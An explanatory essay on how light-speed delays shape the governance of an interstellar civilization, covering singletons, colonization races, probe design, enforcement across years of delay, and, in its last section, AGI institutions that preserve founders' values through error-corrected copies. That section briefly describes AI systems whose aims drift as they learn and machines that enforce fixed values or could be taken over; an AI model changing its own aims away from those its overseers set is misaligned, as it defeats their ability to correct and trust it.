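# Light-speed limits, colonization races and the number of powers in an interstellar civilization

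## What do one power and many powers mean among the stars?

An interstellar civilization is one with settlements around more than one star. Nobody has observed one. The writing on how one might govern itself is mostly theoretical papers, technical reports and essays by physicists, philosophers and economists, who take known physics as fixed and ask what it would allow. Much of this work starts from the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A message between neighbouring stars therefore takes years, and a message across a galaxy takes longer than all of recorded history. A capital several hundred light-years from a revolt would learn of it centuries late.

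A civilization's *polarity* is the number of independent powers that decide what happens in it. A civilization is *multipolar* when it has several powers and none can overrule the rest, as with the world's states today.

A single power is usually called a *singleton*. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, which for Bostrom include taxation and the allocation of territory.

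Bostrom's idea of a singleton includes a world republic or a world dictatorship, but it is much broader than government. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nothing else were strong enough to thwart it, even if it only kept the peace in the background and those living under it hardly noticed it. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same goals, he would count those cultures and their shared goals as one agency too.

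His most useful example for interstellar purposes is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code requires followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can catch and punish cheats, outsiders do better by joining, and the code spreads until everyone has adopted it. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate the whole society's actions, that society is a singleton without a capital or a ruler. A treaty between rivals could work the same way if each of them would lose by breaking it. The weak point is catching cheats, because an observer ten light-years away sees only what a cheat did ten years ago.

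Bostrom argues that a singleton can solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as a race to colonize space that would use up what the economist Robin Hanson calls the *cosmic commons*, the unclaimed resources that go to whoever arrives first. The drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too, and no neighbour is left to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because political organization has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and multinational bodies. That growth all happened on one planet, though, and it is unclear how far the trend would continue once the parts of a society are light-years apart.

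How many powers there are also depends on where one draws the boundary. By Bostrom's definition a government of all Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of it. Yet many singletons could exist in the same universe, provided they were too far apart to affect one another. So polarity is always the polarity of some region, and a civilization could in principle go from one power to many with no rebellion at all, just by spreading until its parts lose contact. (The accelerating expansion of the universe makes that a real possibility, because it sets a reachability horizon beyond which nothing launched now can ever arrive.)

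### How long a message takes

Engineers already run one machine under a long communication delay. On 18 November 2026, after 49 years of flight, NASA's Voyager 1 became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth. Its controllers now need about two days to confirm that a command has worked, and they generally wait for that confirmation before sending more (Greenwood, 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*). The other distances used for the table below come from NASA's *Space Communications*, *Our Nearest Celestial Neighbor?* and *Galaxy Basics*, and from JPL's *Our Neighbor Andromeda* (2010).

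| Path | One-way delay | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 4 to 24 minutes | 8 to 48 minutes |
| Earth to Voyager 1 (November 2026) | 1 day | 2 days |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, in the Alpha Centauri system | 4.25 years | 8.5 years |
| Across the disk of the Milky Way | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |
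| Earth to the Andromeda galaxy | about 2.5 million years | about 5 million years |

Reiss and Feng (2025) point out in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* that faster-than-light travel would require either an enormous amount of exotic matter or a change to the laws of gravity, that is, new physics.

Under known physics, time dilation can shorten a fast trip for the crew, but not for the people at home. A clock on a fast ship runs slow, as seen from home, by the Lorentz factor γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the ship's speed and c the speed of light. Reiss and Feng cite Carl Sagan's figure that a crew accelerating steadily at Earth gravity could reach the centre of the galaxy after 21 years of their own time. But tens of thousands of years would pass on Earth before they returned.

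Reiss and Feng's solution is to put everyone on the ships. If a whole civilization lived at a Lorentz factor of 10,000, a crossing of the galaxy that takes 100,000 years by outside clocks would take its members about ten years. They calculate that a civilization with the power output of one star could manage this. But 10,000 years would pass for anyone outside for each year on board, and Reiss and Feng list the quick rise of adversaries among the dangers.

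### What speed costs

The energy needed to bring a craft of mass m to speed v is (γ − 1)mc². At everyday speeds, doubling the speed takes four times the energy. Near light speed, the energy needed rises much faster because γ grows without limit as v approaches c.

A trip of 100 light-years lasts 111 years at 0.9c, where γ is 2.29, and 101 years at 0.99c, where γ is 7.09. The faster trip saves ten years but takes 6.09/1.29, or about 4.7, times as much energy. Increasing the speed to 0.999c would multiply the energy by another 3.5 and save eleven more months. At its full 22.5 gigawatts and with no losses, China's Three Gorges Dam would need about two months to bring a single kilogram to 0.9c and about nine months to bring it to 0.99c.

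Stopping also takes a lot of fuel. A craft that brakes with its own rocket must carry that fuel, and the fuel it burns first must also slow down the fuel it saves for later, so the starting mass grows exponentially. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) calculates the best case, a perfect rocket that turns all its fuel into light. The craft must weigh at least 3.7 times its payload to stop from γ = 2, and 19.9 times to stop from γ = 10. Real engines would do far worse. Thin interstellar gas is another limit. At γ = 2 it hits the front of the craft as a proton beam of about 46 kilowatts per square metre, and dust grains go off like explosives.

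### When a later craft arrives first

Paying for speed makes more sense when a rival is heading for the same place. Suppose one craft leaves at speed v₁ and another leaves h years later at a higher speed v₂, with both speeds given as fractions of c and the distance L in light-years. The early craft arrives after L/v₁ years. The late one arrives after h + L/v₂ years, counted from the same starting moment. They draw level where those two times are equal, which gives

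L = h / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂).

The earlier, slower craft arrives first at any target closer than L, but the faster craft overtakes it beyond that distance. With speeds of 0.9c and 0.99c and a ten-year head start, L is about 99 light-years. With speeds of 0.5c and 0.9c and the same head start, L is about 11 light-years.

Under this rule, as Sandberg notes, a speed advantage of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay over a billion light-years. Launching early therefore secures nearby stars much better than distant galaxies, unless the early craft already travels at the highest speed anyone can reach. How rival groups should divide their energy between launching more craft and launching faster ones is a separate problem. The rule is only a guide over intergalactic distances because it treats space as static.

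The same arithmetic applies to a civilization with no rivals, which might be overtaken by its own descendants. The astrophysicist René Heller (2017) studied this problem in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, building on a 2006 calculation by Kennedy. Waiting a year brings an earlier arrival only if a year of progress shortens the trip by more than a year. Kennedy had assumed that top speeds grow by 1.4% a year, and found that the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's Star, six light-years away, was 712 years off. Heller measured the growth from an 1804 steam locomotive to Voyager 1 and got 4.72% a year, a doubling every 15 years. At that rate, waiting no longer helps once a trip takes less than about 22 years. He did not claim that the trend will continue, and current speeds are far too low for such a trip. Voyager 1 moves at about 17 kilometres a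 second, or 0.000057c, and at that speed the nearest star is some 75,000 years away.

### Why fast expansion looks feasible

Despite that starting point, much of this literature assumes craft that travel at half the speed of light or more, largely because of one design in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wanted to know whether a civilization with one star's resources could send craft to every galaxy it could ever reach.

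The design begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining and so produces more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the planet is usable, that the collectors are one-third efficient, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four. The result is a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its light. Spread evenly over a sphere at Mercury's distance, the usable half of the planet would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which is more than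 enough for mirrors.

The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns or lasers, so the craft need fuel only for braking. Each craft is a *probe*, which carries no crew and, on arrival, builds copies of itself and an industrial base from local material. The part that does the building, the replicator, weighs 30 grams in the main version. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas. They assume two probes for each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 0.99c, to allow for losses to dust. The last two columns of the table show how long the swarm, at full output, would take to supply the energy for the entire launch.

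| Braking method | Launch speed | Probe mass (30 g replicator) | Galaxies reached | Output needed, 30 g replicator | Output needed, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
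| None (cosmic expansion slows the probe) | 0.99c | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star. In each galaxy, the arriving replicator builds a new swarm and sends it to the surrounding stars, so two or three generations of probes can reach nearly everything.

None of this hardware exists. Armstrong and Sandberg's design broadly assumes that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature already does, including self-replication and intelligence, and that they can automate any task they can perform. Their argument for a 30-gram replicator is essentially that an acorn weighs about a gram and builds an oak. In a 2018 talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong called completing the loop of mining and energy "the main assumption". Even an inefficient loop would give exponential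 growth, and the details would hardly matter, but without one Mercury could not be taken apart in any reasonable time.

The replicator's mass matters more for politics than for feasibility. Even 11,400 years of collecting a star's output is short compared with a flight lasting millions of years. But a faction might be able to collect six hours of that output, while collecting it for 11,400 years would be a project for whoever controls the star.

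Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable points. The number of probes needed per galaxy rises exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. For the farthest galaxies at 0.99c, their formula gives about 31 probes per galaxy, or about 700 trillion with ten times the dust. They accept that in such a universe even leaving our local group of galaxies would be problematic.

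Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated that a full swarm on random orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun would begin destroying itself within a year, as fragments from each collision caused more collisions. This is a bigger problem for an abandoned swarm than for a working one, and Armstrong and Sandberg had already assumed that the collectors would steer, but the steering has to work throughout the decades of construction. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) shows that some arrangements of orbiting reflectors keep their orbits without active control, and that stacking the orbits in parallel planes could in principle reduce collisions.

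No civilization seems to have spread between galaxies yet. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping (2026) uses a deliberately simple model in which self-copying probes start spreading between galaxies 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Probes travelling at 0.1c would have overrun half the universe by now if they arose more often than about once per million galaxies. Near light speed, once per billion galaxies would be enough. The lack of any sign of such probes could mean that the engineering is harder than Armstrong and Sandberg suppose, but it is equally consistent with the engineering working and civilizations able to attempt it being extremely rare.

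## Can one authority enforce its orders across years of delay?

Under current law, a government on Earth would have authority over a starship it launched. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects and people it launches, and it must provide "continuing supervision" of private missions. Haqq-Misra (2023) points out in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that these terms cover interstellar space as well as the Moon. He also expects that communication delays may force some local autonomy. To enforce its legal authority, a government would have to send force, or make a believable threat of it, across several light-years.

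### From revolt to response

Suppose a colony 10 light-years away throws out its governor. The news has to reach the centre, the centre has to decide what to do, and a fleet has to make the crossing. For a distance of D light-years, a decision that takes d years and a fleet speed of v (as a fraction of light speed), force arrives

D + d + D/v

years after the revolt. In this example the news arrives in year 10. If the centre has a fleet waiting and sends it the same day at 0.9c, the fleet arrives 11.1 years later, in year 21.1. The rebels see the launch in year 20, which gives them about thirteen months' warning. The centre does not learn who won until year 31. Faster ships would hardly help, since a fleet at almost the speed of light would still arrive just after year 20.

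A colony that doubles its industrial capacity every five years grows about nineteenfold in those 21.1 years. The centre has to plan its fleet against a colony of that size, but its latest news dates from the day of the revolt. The colony's capacity grows by another 15% for each year the centre spends deliberating.

It does not help much if the centre is growing just as fast. The fleet leaves in year 10 and stops growing, while the colony goes through another 2.2 doublings before it arrives. Relative to its target, the fleet loses a factor of 4.7 in flight. (A fleet that could copy itself on arrival would recover some of this, but it would need time and raw material in a system that the rebels already occupy.)

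A colony might run out of local resources first. If it already uses a tenth of its star's light, it can grow only tenfold before it needs another star. At the pace of the Mercury scheme that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed, even a very young colony could reach that limit within decades. But it would then have as much power as the centre can draw from a similar star. The centre could have more only by drawing on several stars, which it would have to coordinate across the same kind of delay.

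### Delay and the speed of local change

The table shows the factor by which a colony would grow before a fleet travelling at 0.9c could reach it, assuming no time is lost on the decision. The 30-year column uses the observed growth rate of humanity's energy supply, which had doubled in the previous 30 years according to Wright and colleagues (2014) in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*.

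| Distance | Fleet arrives after | Growth, doubling every 30 years | Growth, doubling every 5 years | Growth, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 light-years | 9 years | 1.2 times | 3.5 times | 500 times |
| 10 light-years | 21 years | 1.6 times | 19 times | 2.3 million times |
| 100 light-years | 211 years | 130 times | resources run out first | resources run out first |

So a colony's distance in light-years matters less than how many times it doubles during the delay. At the nearest star, a slow-growing colony would look much the same when the fleet arrived, but a fast-growing one would look different.

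Wright and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture. They argue that a shared culture depends on people acting together, which gets harder as messages slow down and coercion becomes remote. They think a single culture becomes impossible once the delay is a large part of a lifetime, or much longer than cultures take to change. An "interstellar Napoleon" could not rule anything farther away than light travels in a lifetime. This would leave separate civilizations that resemble each other only because they have a common origin. Wright and colleagues argue by analogy with European colonies rather than from a model, and they assume that coordination requires messages, though colonies built to a shared design might need fewer of them.

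A light-lifetime can also change in length. It would grow if people lived longer and shrink if minds ran faster, because faster minds would experience more between one message and the next. If the colonists were minds running on computers at a thousand times human speed, they would live through 21,000 years of their own history before the fleet arrived. Even a radio message to Mars would seem to them to take three to seventeen days. Mines and factories would not necessarily speed up too, so the colony might go through many governments while its physical capacity grew only a little.

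A central authority could never hear from its most distant colonies. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, considered a civilization that spreads between galaxies at close to light speed. Colonies in most of the volume it eventually occupies are too far away to send a signal back to the home galaxy.

### What empires managed under sail

Britain faced a shorter version of this delay when its American colonies rebelled. Fighting broke out between British troops and colonists in Massachusetts on 19 April 1775, and the news reached London 39 days later. Britain's main army began landing at New York in early July 1776, more than fourteen months after the first shots. Britain had spent most of that time deciding what to do and gathering ships and troops, and its garrison in Boston had already sailed away after a long siege. The colonies'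 population was doubling about every 25 years, so it grew by only about 3% before the army arrived. At 10 light-years and the same growth rate, it would have grown by 80%. Britain still lost the war, and an interstellar centre could expect its colonies to grow far more before its forces arrived.

The Dutch East India Company ran a trading empire across a longer delay. Ships took about eight months to get from the Netherlands to Batavia, now Jakarta, so getting an answer to a letter took well over a year. In July 1619 the Dutch and English companies agreed in Europe to stop fighting each other in Asia. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the Dutch governor-general, didn't hear about it until the following spring, and his ships kept capturing English ones in the meantime. The company still lasted nearly two centuries. Its directors could not supervise Coen from month to month, but he depended on them for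 ships, silver and recruits, and many of his officials hoped to go home rich.

None of that carries over well to interstellar colonies. An official 10 light-years out would need 22 years for the round trip by the clocks at home, and a colony that far away cannot live on shipments. The colony might also outgrow its home world between two messages, a risk the company never faced with Batavia and the Netherlands.

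The historical comparison works much better inside the Solar System. The political scientist Daniel Deudney measures "effective distance" by the time a message takes. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, uses this measure to argue that the whole Solar System is smaller than the United States was in 1787. A signal reaches Pluto in about five hours, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. The comparison fails even for the nearest star, because an exchange of messages takes years.

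### Controlling a colony without sending a fleet

A garrison removes the travel time, because the force is already there. But the garrison could change sides, and the centre would find out ten years later. Soldiers cannot rotate home every few years, so they marry locally or raise their replacements locally, and in time they become an armed part of the local population. The English East India Company's Bengal army began the Indian revolt of 1857. If the garrison stays the same size while the colony grows nineteenfold, its relative strength falls by 95%, and if it grows by taxing the colony, it becomes the local government.

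Machines with fixed loyalties would avoid some of this, but then control comes from how the centre designed them and no longer from orders.

The same problem arises with a single governor. The centre can promise a reward or threaten dismissal, but a letter of dismissal takes ten years to arrive and the replacement takes eleven. Conditions in space might also give a governor great power over a colony. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that people who depend on each other to survive in lethal surroundings can be tightly controlled. But that control belongs to whoever runs the local air supply, so a governor could keep a colony obedient for centuries and still disobey the centre.

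Punishing hostages is a little quicker than sending a fleet. The centre can punish them in year 10, the colony hears about it in year 20, and a stronger colony is no harder to punish this way. The threat works only on people who care about the hostages. It might restrain the founders of a colony, who left family or property behind, but their great-grandchildren would have much less to lose.

The centre could also send forces on a schedule instead of waiting for news of a revolt. If a fleet left every two years, one would reach the rebels within two years of their revolt. But that fleet would have set out eleven years before it arrived, with plans based on information that was already ten years old. The centre would have to keep sending warships indefinitely to every colony it wanted to hold, and supply the energy for each to travel at near-light speed.

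Withholding supplies would be the easiest way to enforce orders if colonies depended on them. Haqq-Misra notes that a settlement on Mars could receive deliveries about every 26 months, which Earth could withhold. Interstellar missions, however, have to be self-sufficient. Designers who enable a probe to build an industrial base from local rock give up this kind of control over it.

Information is easier to send than warships. *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, an opinion essay in The Space Review mostly about the Solar System, describes possible embargoes enforced by expired access keys instead of naval patrols. Applied to a colony 10 light-years away, this would mean machinery that stops unless the centre keeps sending new codes. When the colony revolts, ten years' worth of codes are already on their way, and the centre sends another ten years' worth before it hears the news. The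 machines therefore keep running until year 20, and the rebels have physical possession of them the whole time. Shortening the period each code covers would not help, because the delay comes from the signals' travel time. A device in the colony could check for loyalty and shut the machines down at once, but it would have the same role as a garrison. The system would also kill loyal colonies if the transmitter failed.

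### Does peace require a central power?

If these methods mostly fail, an interstellar civilization might have no one able to stop wars within it. Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) makes a version of this argument about the Solar System. In Crawford's account, Deudney thinks expansion is safe only if restraining institutions grow as fast as the power they must restrain, and he doubts that humans will manage this. Once people live on several worlds, a world government on Earth would be one government among many, facing outside threats that could push it towards tyranny. He dismisses a government for all the worlds as impractical, partly by comparison with failed attempts to federate the British Empire. His objection is more political than physical, since radio delays within the Solar System are short.

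Émile Torres, writing as Phil Torres, extended the argument to interstellar settlement in a 2018 Nautilus essay inspired by Deudney's forthcoming book. Natural selection and deliberate redesign would turn scattered settlers into different species, with minds and cultures that others could not understand. Mutual suspicion would then lead each side to arm itself and to see the other's defences as preparations for attack, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Thomas Hobbes's solution was the Leviathan, a power strong enough to keep everyone else in order.

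Torres thinks that distance rules out a Leviathan in space, meaning a single authority that keeps the peace by force. Its enforcers would arrive too late to be useful, like police who turn up three weeks after a robbery. A ship sent in 2018 at a quarter of light speed to Gliese 581, 20 light-years away, would arrive around 2098, and news of its arrival would reach Earth around 2118. Deterrence would be unreliable too, because a victim might not know which of perhaps billions of nearby species to strike back at.

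In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher lays out an argument that peace in space needs a Leviathan and that a Leviathan in space is impossible, so if we colonize space, we cannot rule out a catastrophic war. Danaher notes that this conclusion is fairly modest, since it does not imply that such a war is likely. He also doubts the first premise. Hobbes's trap requires rivals who compete for the same scarce resources and can threaten each other. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have less to fight about, and he asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing.

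Torres considered other routes to peace, such as democracy and trade. Some theories hold that democracies rarely fight each other and that trading partners rarely do, but Torres argued that nobody can guarantee the colonies will be democracies or will trade.

In a longer reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković accuses Torres of treating very different distances alike. He considers delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System trivial, and delays of years or decades comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. He thinks only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. Ćirković also argues that aggression and territorial instincts come from biological evolution, so we should not assume that post-biological beings will have them. He adds that if diversity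 leads to war, the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth, where enemies can reach each other far more easily.

His comparison with ancient empires seems too generous. He gives no figures, and no ancient empire waited decades for a message. A ruler who lived long enough might wait that long, but the colony would still have grown and changed in the meantime.

Ćirković's military argument is better, but it makes central rule over star systems less plausible, which is a problem for him. He expects defenders of a planetary system to have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, logistics and the ability to concentrate their forces, while attackers could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. If he is right, wars of plunder make little sense, which favors peace between star systems. But a rebel colony would have the same advantage against its own government,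 even at the distances where he compares the delay to an ancient empire's. This brings him close to Torres on central rule, and they mainly disagree about whether scattered colonies would need a ruler to stay at peace.

Crawford proposes a federation instead, in which colonies join from their foundation and local governments handle all local matters. He makes this case for the Solar System but was less sure about the stars. In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), he wrote that political unification looks hopeless without faster-than-light communication, then asked whether it has to be hopeless. A federation might still be able to handle slow matters. If two colonies both want to settle a third star and their ships need decades to get there, a ruling that takes twenty years could arrive in time to be useful. A response that slow would be no use against a coup, and the colony that lost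 the dispute might ignore the ruling.

### Can a whole galaxy share one set of rules?

A weaker kind of authority would be a set of norms that every civilization learns from the first one. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques* (2016), the astronomer Duncan Forgan tested how far such influence could reach. He was studying the zoo hypothesis, the idea that alien civilizations have agreed not to contact Earth. The hypothesis requires all of them to be in touch, because a civilization that never heard of the agreement could break it.

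Forgan's simulation scatters civilizations around a ring between about 20,000 and 33,000 light-years from the galactic centre and gives each a random starting date and lifetime. The earliest becomes the leader of a group. A later civilization joins if a signal from the leader could have reached it before it emerged and the two can communicate before either dies out. Those the leader cannot reach form new groups by the same rule. Forgan ran each combination of settings 30 times and counted the groups.

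In Forgan's model, civilizations with an average lifetime of 100,000 years and starting dates spread over about a million years settled into around three groups once there were more than 1,000 of them. When he spread the starting dates over 100 million years, every civilization was alone in its group until there were more than 300. An earlier paper by Hair had suggested that a long gap between the first and second civilizations would help the first set the rules for everyone. Forgan found the opposite, because in his model the first civilization has usually died by the time any other can listen. A single very long-lived early civilization also failed to unite the galaxy.

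Forgan found that 500 civilizations formed a single group if they lasted long enough. He gives inconsistent figures for the lifetime required: about 250,000 years in his results, more than a million in his conclusions and several million in his abstract. He also ignores the motion of the stars, and he accepts that separate groups could meet later and agree on common rules.

The civilizations in Forgan's model arise independently, which makes forming a single group harder in one way than it would be for a civilization spreading from one star. Colonists would leave home already knowing the rules, so they would all begin in one group. But Forgan's test is very easy to pass. A civilization counts as part of the group if it could have heard the leader, whether or not it listens, and nobody in the model has to enforce anything.

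### Fugitives

People who want to escape an authority could also leave their colony. Suppose a group flees at 0.9c and local police follow a year later at 0.99c. By the overtaking rule, the police catch up after about 10 light-years, so the fugitives reach any nearer star first.

The fugitives do far better if the pursuit has to come from a centre 10 light-years behind them. The news takes 10 years to reach the centre, and the pursuers need another 10.1 years to reach the place where the chase began. This 20.1-year head start keeps the fugitives ahead for 199 light-years. If they settle 50 light-years out, they have 15 years before the pursuers arrive, enough for their capacity to grow eightfold if it doubles every five years. The pursuers also have to know which star to search. If the fugitives can already travel at the highest speed anyone can reach, the pursuers can never catch them in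 flight.

In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) studied this kind of chase. They assumed, much as in the Mercury scheme, that future people can copy natural processes and expand their manufacturing to make full use of any new resources. Escape and expansion then become relatively easy for any reasonably sized group in space. They expected competing groups either to flee at a significant fraction of light speed or to expand massively and claim as many resources as they can. An authority could also expand to prevent escape, by occupying the places where fugitives might go.

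If escape is that easy, an authority that cannot stop people from leaving has to reach their destinations before they do. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the result depends heavily on who starts expanding first. An authority that gets there first also ends up with many new outposts, each light-years away and able to build whatever it likes from local material. If one of them revolts, the authority will hear about it years later.

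## Can far-apart copies act as one power without talking?

An authority whose orders would reach its settlements too late might be able to do without them. If every settlement shared the centre's aims and way of making decisions, each could act alone and still do what the centre would have wanted. The delay would do little harm as long as nobody's aims changed.

Human colonists are badly suited to acting as one power without talking, since they die and their children grow up with different ideas. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think institutions run by such AI could faithfully pursue any of a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

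For an interstellar civilization, the full scheme would have five steps:

1. The founders decide on their aims before the first launch and record them in detail.
2. Every craft carries an exact copy of that record.
3. Each settlement keeps several copies, compares them regularly and replaces any that differ from the majority.
4. At longer intervals, settlements compare their copies with each other by radio and correct any differences, which is called resynchronization.
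5. Each star system has an enforcer, a machine that is loyal to the recorded aims and strong enough to stop anyone there from abandoning them.

A written constitution would probably leave too much open. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about moral problems raised by newer technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an AI that had learned in detail what the founders meant, or an emulation, which is a digital copy of a particular person's brain. The drawback of emulations is that people's aims are partly about themselves, so exact copies of a ruler might each want power for themselves and become rivals.

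The founders could also send the record by radio after the craft leaves. Physicist Max Tegmark's *Our Next Billion Years* describes probes that land, build an antenna and receive detailed instructions from home at the speed of light. On a ten-light-year flight at half the speed of light, the founders could revise their instructions for ten years after launch and still have them arrive with the probe. The probe would need a way to check that the signal came from home.

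### How far voting can go

Random copying errors are the easiest problem to solve. Suppose a settlement keeps five copies of its aims, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are corrupted. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.0000098. Including the much rarer cases of four or five corrupted copies barely changes the total, so the chance of a corrupted majority is about 1 in 100,000.

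That is still too often for a whole galaxy. The last column of the table shows how many of 100 billion settlements would have a corrupted majority after one round of checks. 100 billion is a low estimate of the number of stars in the Milky Way.

| Copies in each settlement | Chance of a corrupted majority | Expected number among 100 billion settlements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 billion |
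| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 30 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1,200 |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 0.06 |

Extra copies take few resources, so a civilization could make this kind of error as rare as it liked. Computing reliably is not much harder than storing data reliably. Finnveden and colleagues cite work going back to John von Neumann showing that the hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from a billion operations to a billion billion would roughly double the number of times the machines have to repeat each operation.

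In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden applied the same method to ordinary computer memory, using an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. A single stored bit would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. Finnveden then supposed that a computer stores each bit several times and resets each group of copies to its majority value once a day. With three copies, a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would pick up about two million errors in a billion years. With five, it would have about a 99.99% chance of picking up none.

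A daily reset works only for copies that are close together. Settlements at different stars have to wait years to compare theirs, which gives more of them time to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a settlement as a whole has a 1% chance of going wrong in any thousand years. If five settlements compare themselves every thousand years and repair any that have changed, a majority will be corrupted about once in 100 million years. If distance limits them to comparing every 10,000 years, a majority will be corrupted about once in 1.3 million years.

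Errors are also harder to repair between stars than in a computer, which can overwrite a faulty bit. A settlement with its own star and industry has to accept the correction, or somebody has to force it to.

### Errors that a vote cannot catch

The table assumes that copies go wrong independently. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw that all the copies share, the majority's error rate will be about 100 times the five-copy figure, and adding more copies will not help. A mistake by the founders would be a shared flaw, because exact copying would carry it to every star. Damage to a probe's memory in flight would also be shared by all the copies in a settlement if the whole settlement grows from that one probe. Identical settlements also lose some of the safety of being spread out, because whatever destroys one of them from within could destroy them all.

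Learning is a harder problem. Finnveden and colleagues note that error correction protects stored data and makes programs run correctly, but does not stop a correctly running program from changing its own aims. An AI has to learn about the world to be useful. If its values are mixed up with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be, they could drift as it learns, even without any copying errors.

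To limit it, they suggest keeping the original mind in storage and starting a fresh copy whenever a hard question comes up. The institution could brief several fresh copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and see whether they agree. It could also frequently reset its working systems to an earlier, well-tested state, and have less experienced copies supervise the most experienced ones. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could avoid it or, in the extreme, halt philosophy or technology altogether. They admit that resetting minds like this might be seriously wrong if the minds can suffer.

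Finnveden and colleagues are confident that values can be stored, but less confident that AI systems can be kept faithful to them. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless aliens interfere. They support this only with argument, because nobody has run such an institution.

Light delay limits one of their main safeguards. For complicated values, they would prefer other systems to consult a central source of interpretation, as far as communication allows. They think that if each part of the institution interpreted the values for itself, the parts would be more likely to end up with slightly different values, and perhaps in conflict. But a settlement ten light-years away waits 20 years for a ruling, so it has to decide anything urgent itself. Their solution is for distant colonies to agree in advance on a procedure for settling any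 differences when they meet again. That would work for honest disagreements, as long as both sides still accepted the procedure.

Voting also cannot distinguish corruption from improvement. Suppose one settlement thinks for 10,000 years and finds a real mistake in the founders' ethics. The other four see a copy that no longer matches and try to change it back. The founders could allow for this by letting the aims change only through approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But settlements that reflect separately may reach different conclusions. Tegmark imagines some civilizations with practically unchangeable goals and others that would change theirs if they heard a good enough argument. A neighbour's broadcast could therefore persuade an open-minded settlement to change its goals, even if nothing had malfunctioned.

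Finally, somebody could take over the checking system. Whoever controls the machine that compares the five copies can replace all five at once, and every later check will confirm the new version. Finnveden and colleagues answer that loyal AI systems could greatly outnumber everyone else and watch each other, but they assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. A new settlement might begin as a few machines on an asteroid, and for a while it would have few loyal AI systems with which to outnumber an intruder.

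### Predicting a settlement instead of asking it

A settlement could also try to work out what the others want by simulating them. The expedition would leave with digital copies of the main decision makers at home, and home would keep copies of the expedition's leaders. Each side could then question its copies of the other and get answers immediately.

The answers would get worse with time, because the originals would keep having experiences that their copies lacked, and some would die or lose power. Running the simulation many times would average out random errors, but it would not show how the real leaders had changed. The two sides could exchange new copies, perhaps once a century between the Sun and Alpha Centauri, and far less often across a galaxy. Leaders could also freeze their own aims to keep the old copies accurate. But if only the leaders did this, their people would eventually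 live under rulers with values from the distant past. Freezing everyone's aims would avoid that, but it would end moral and political change.

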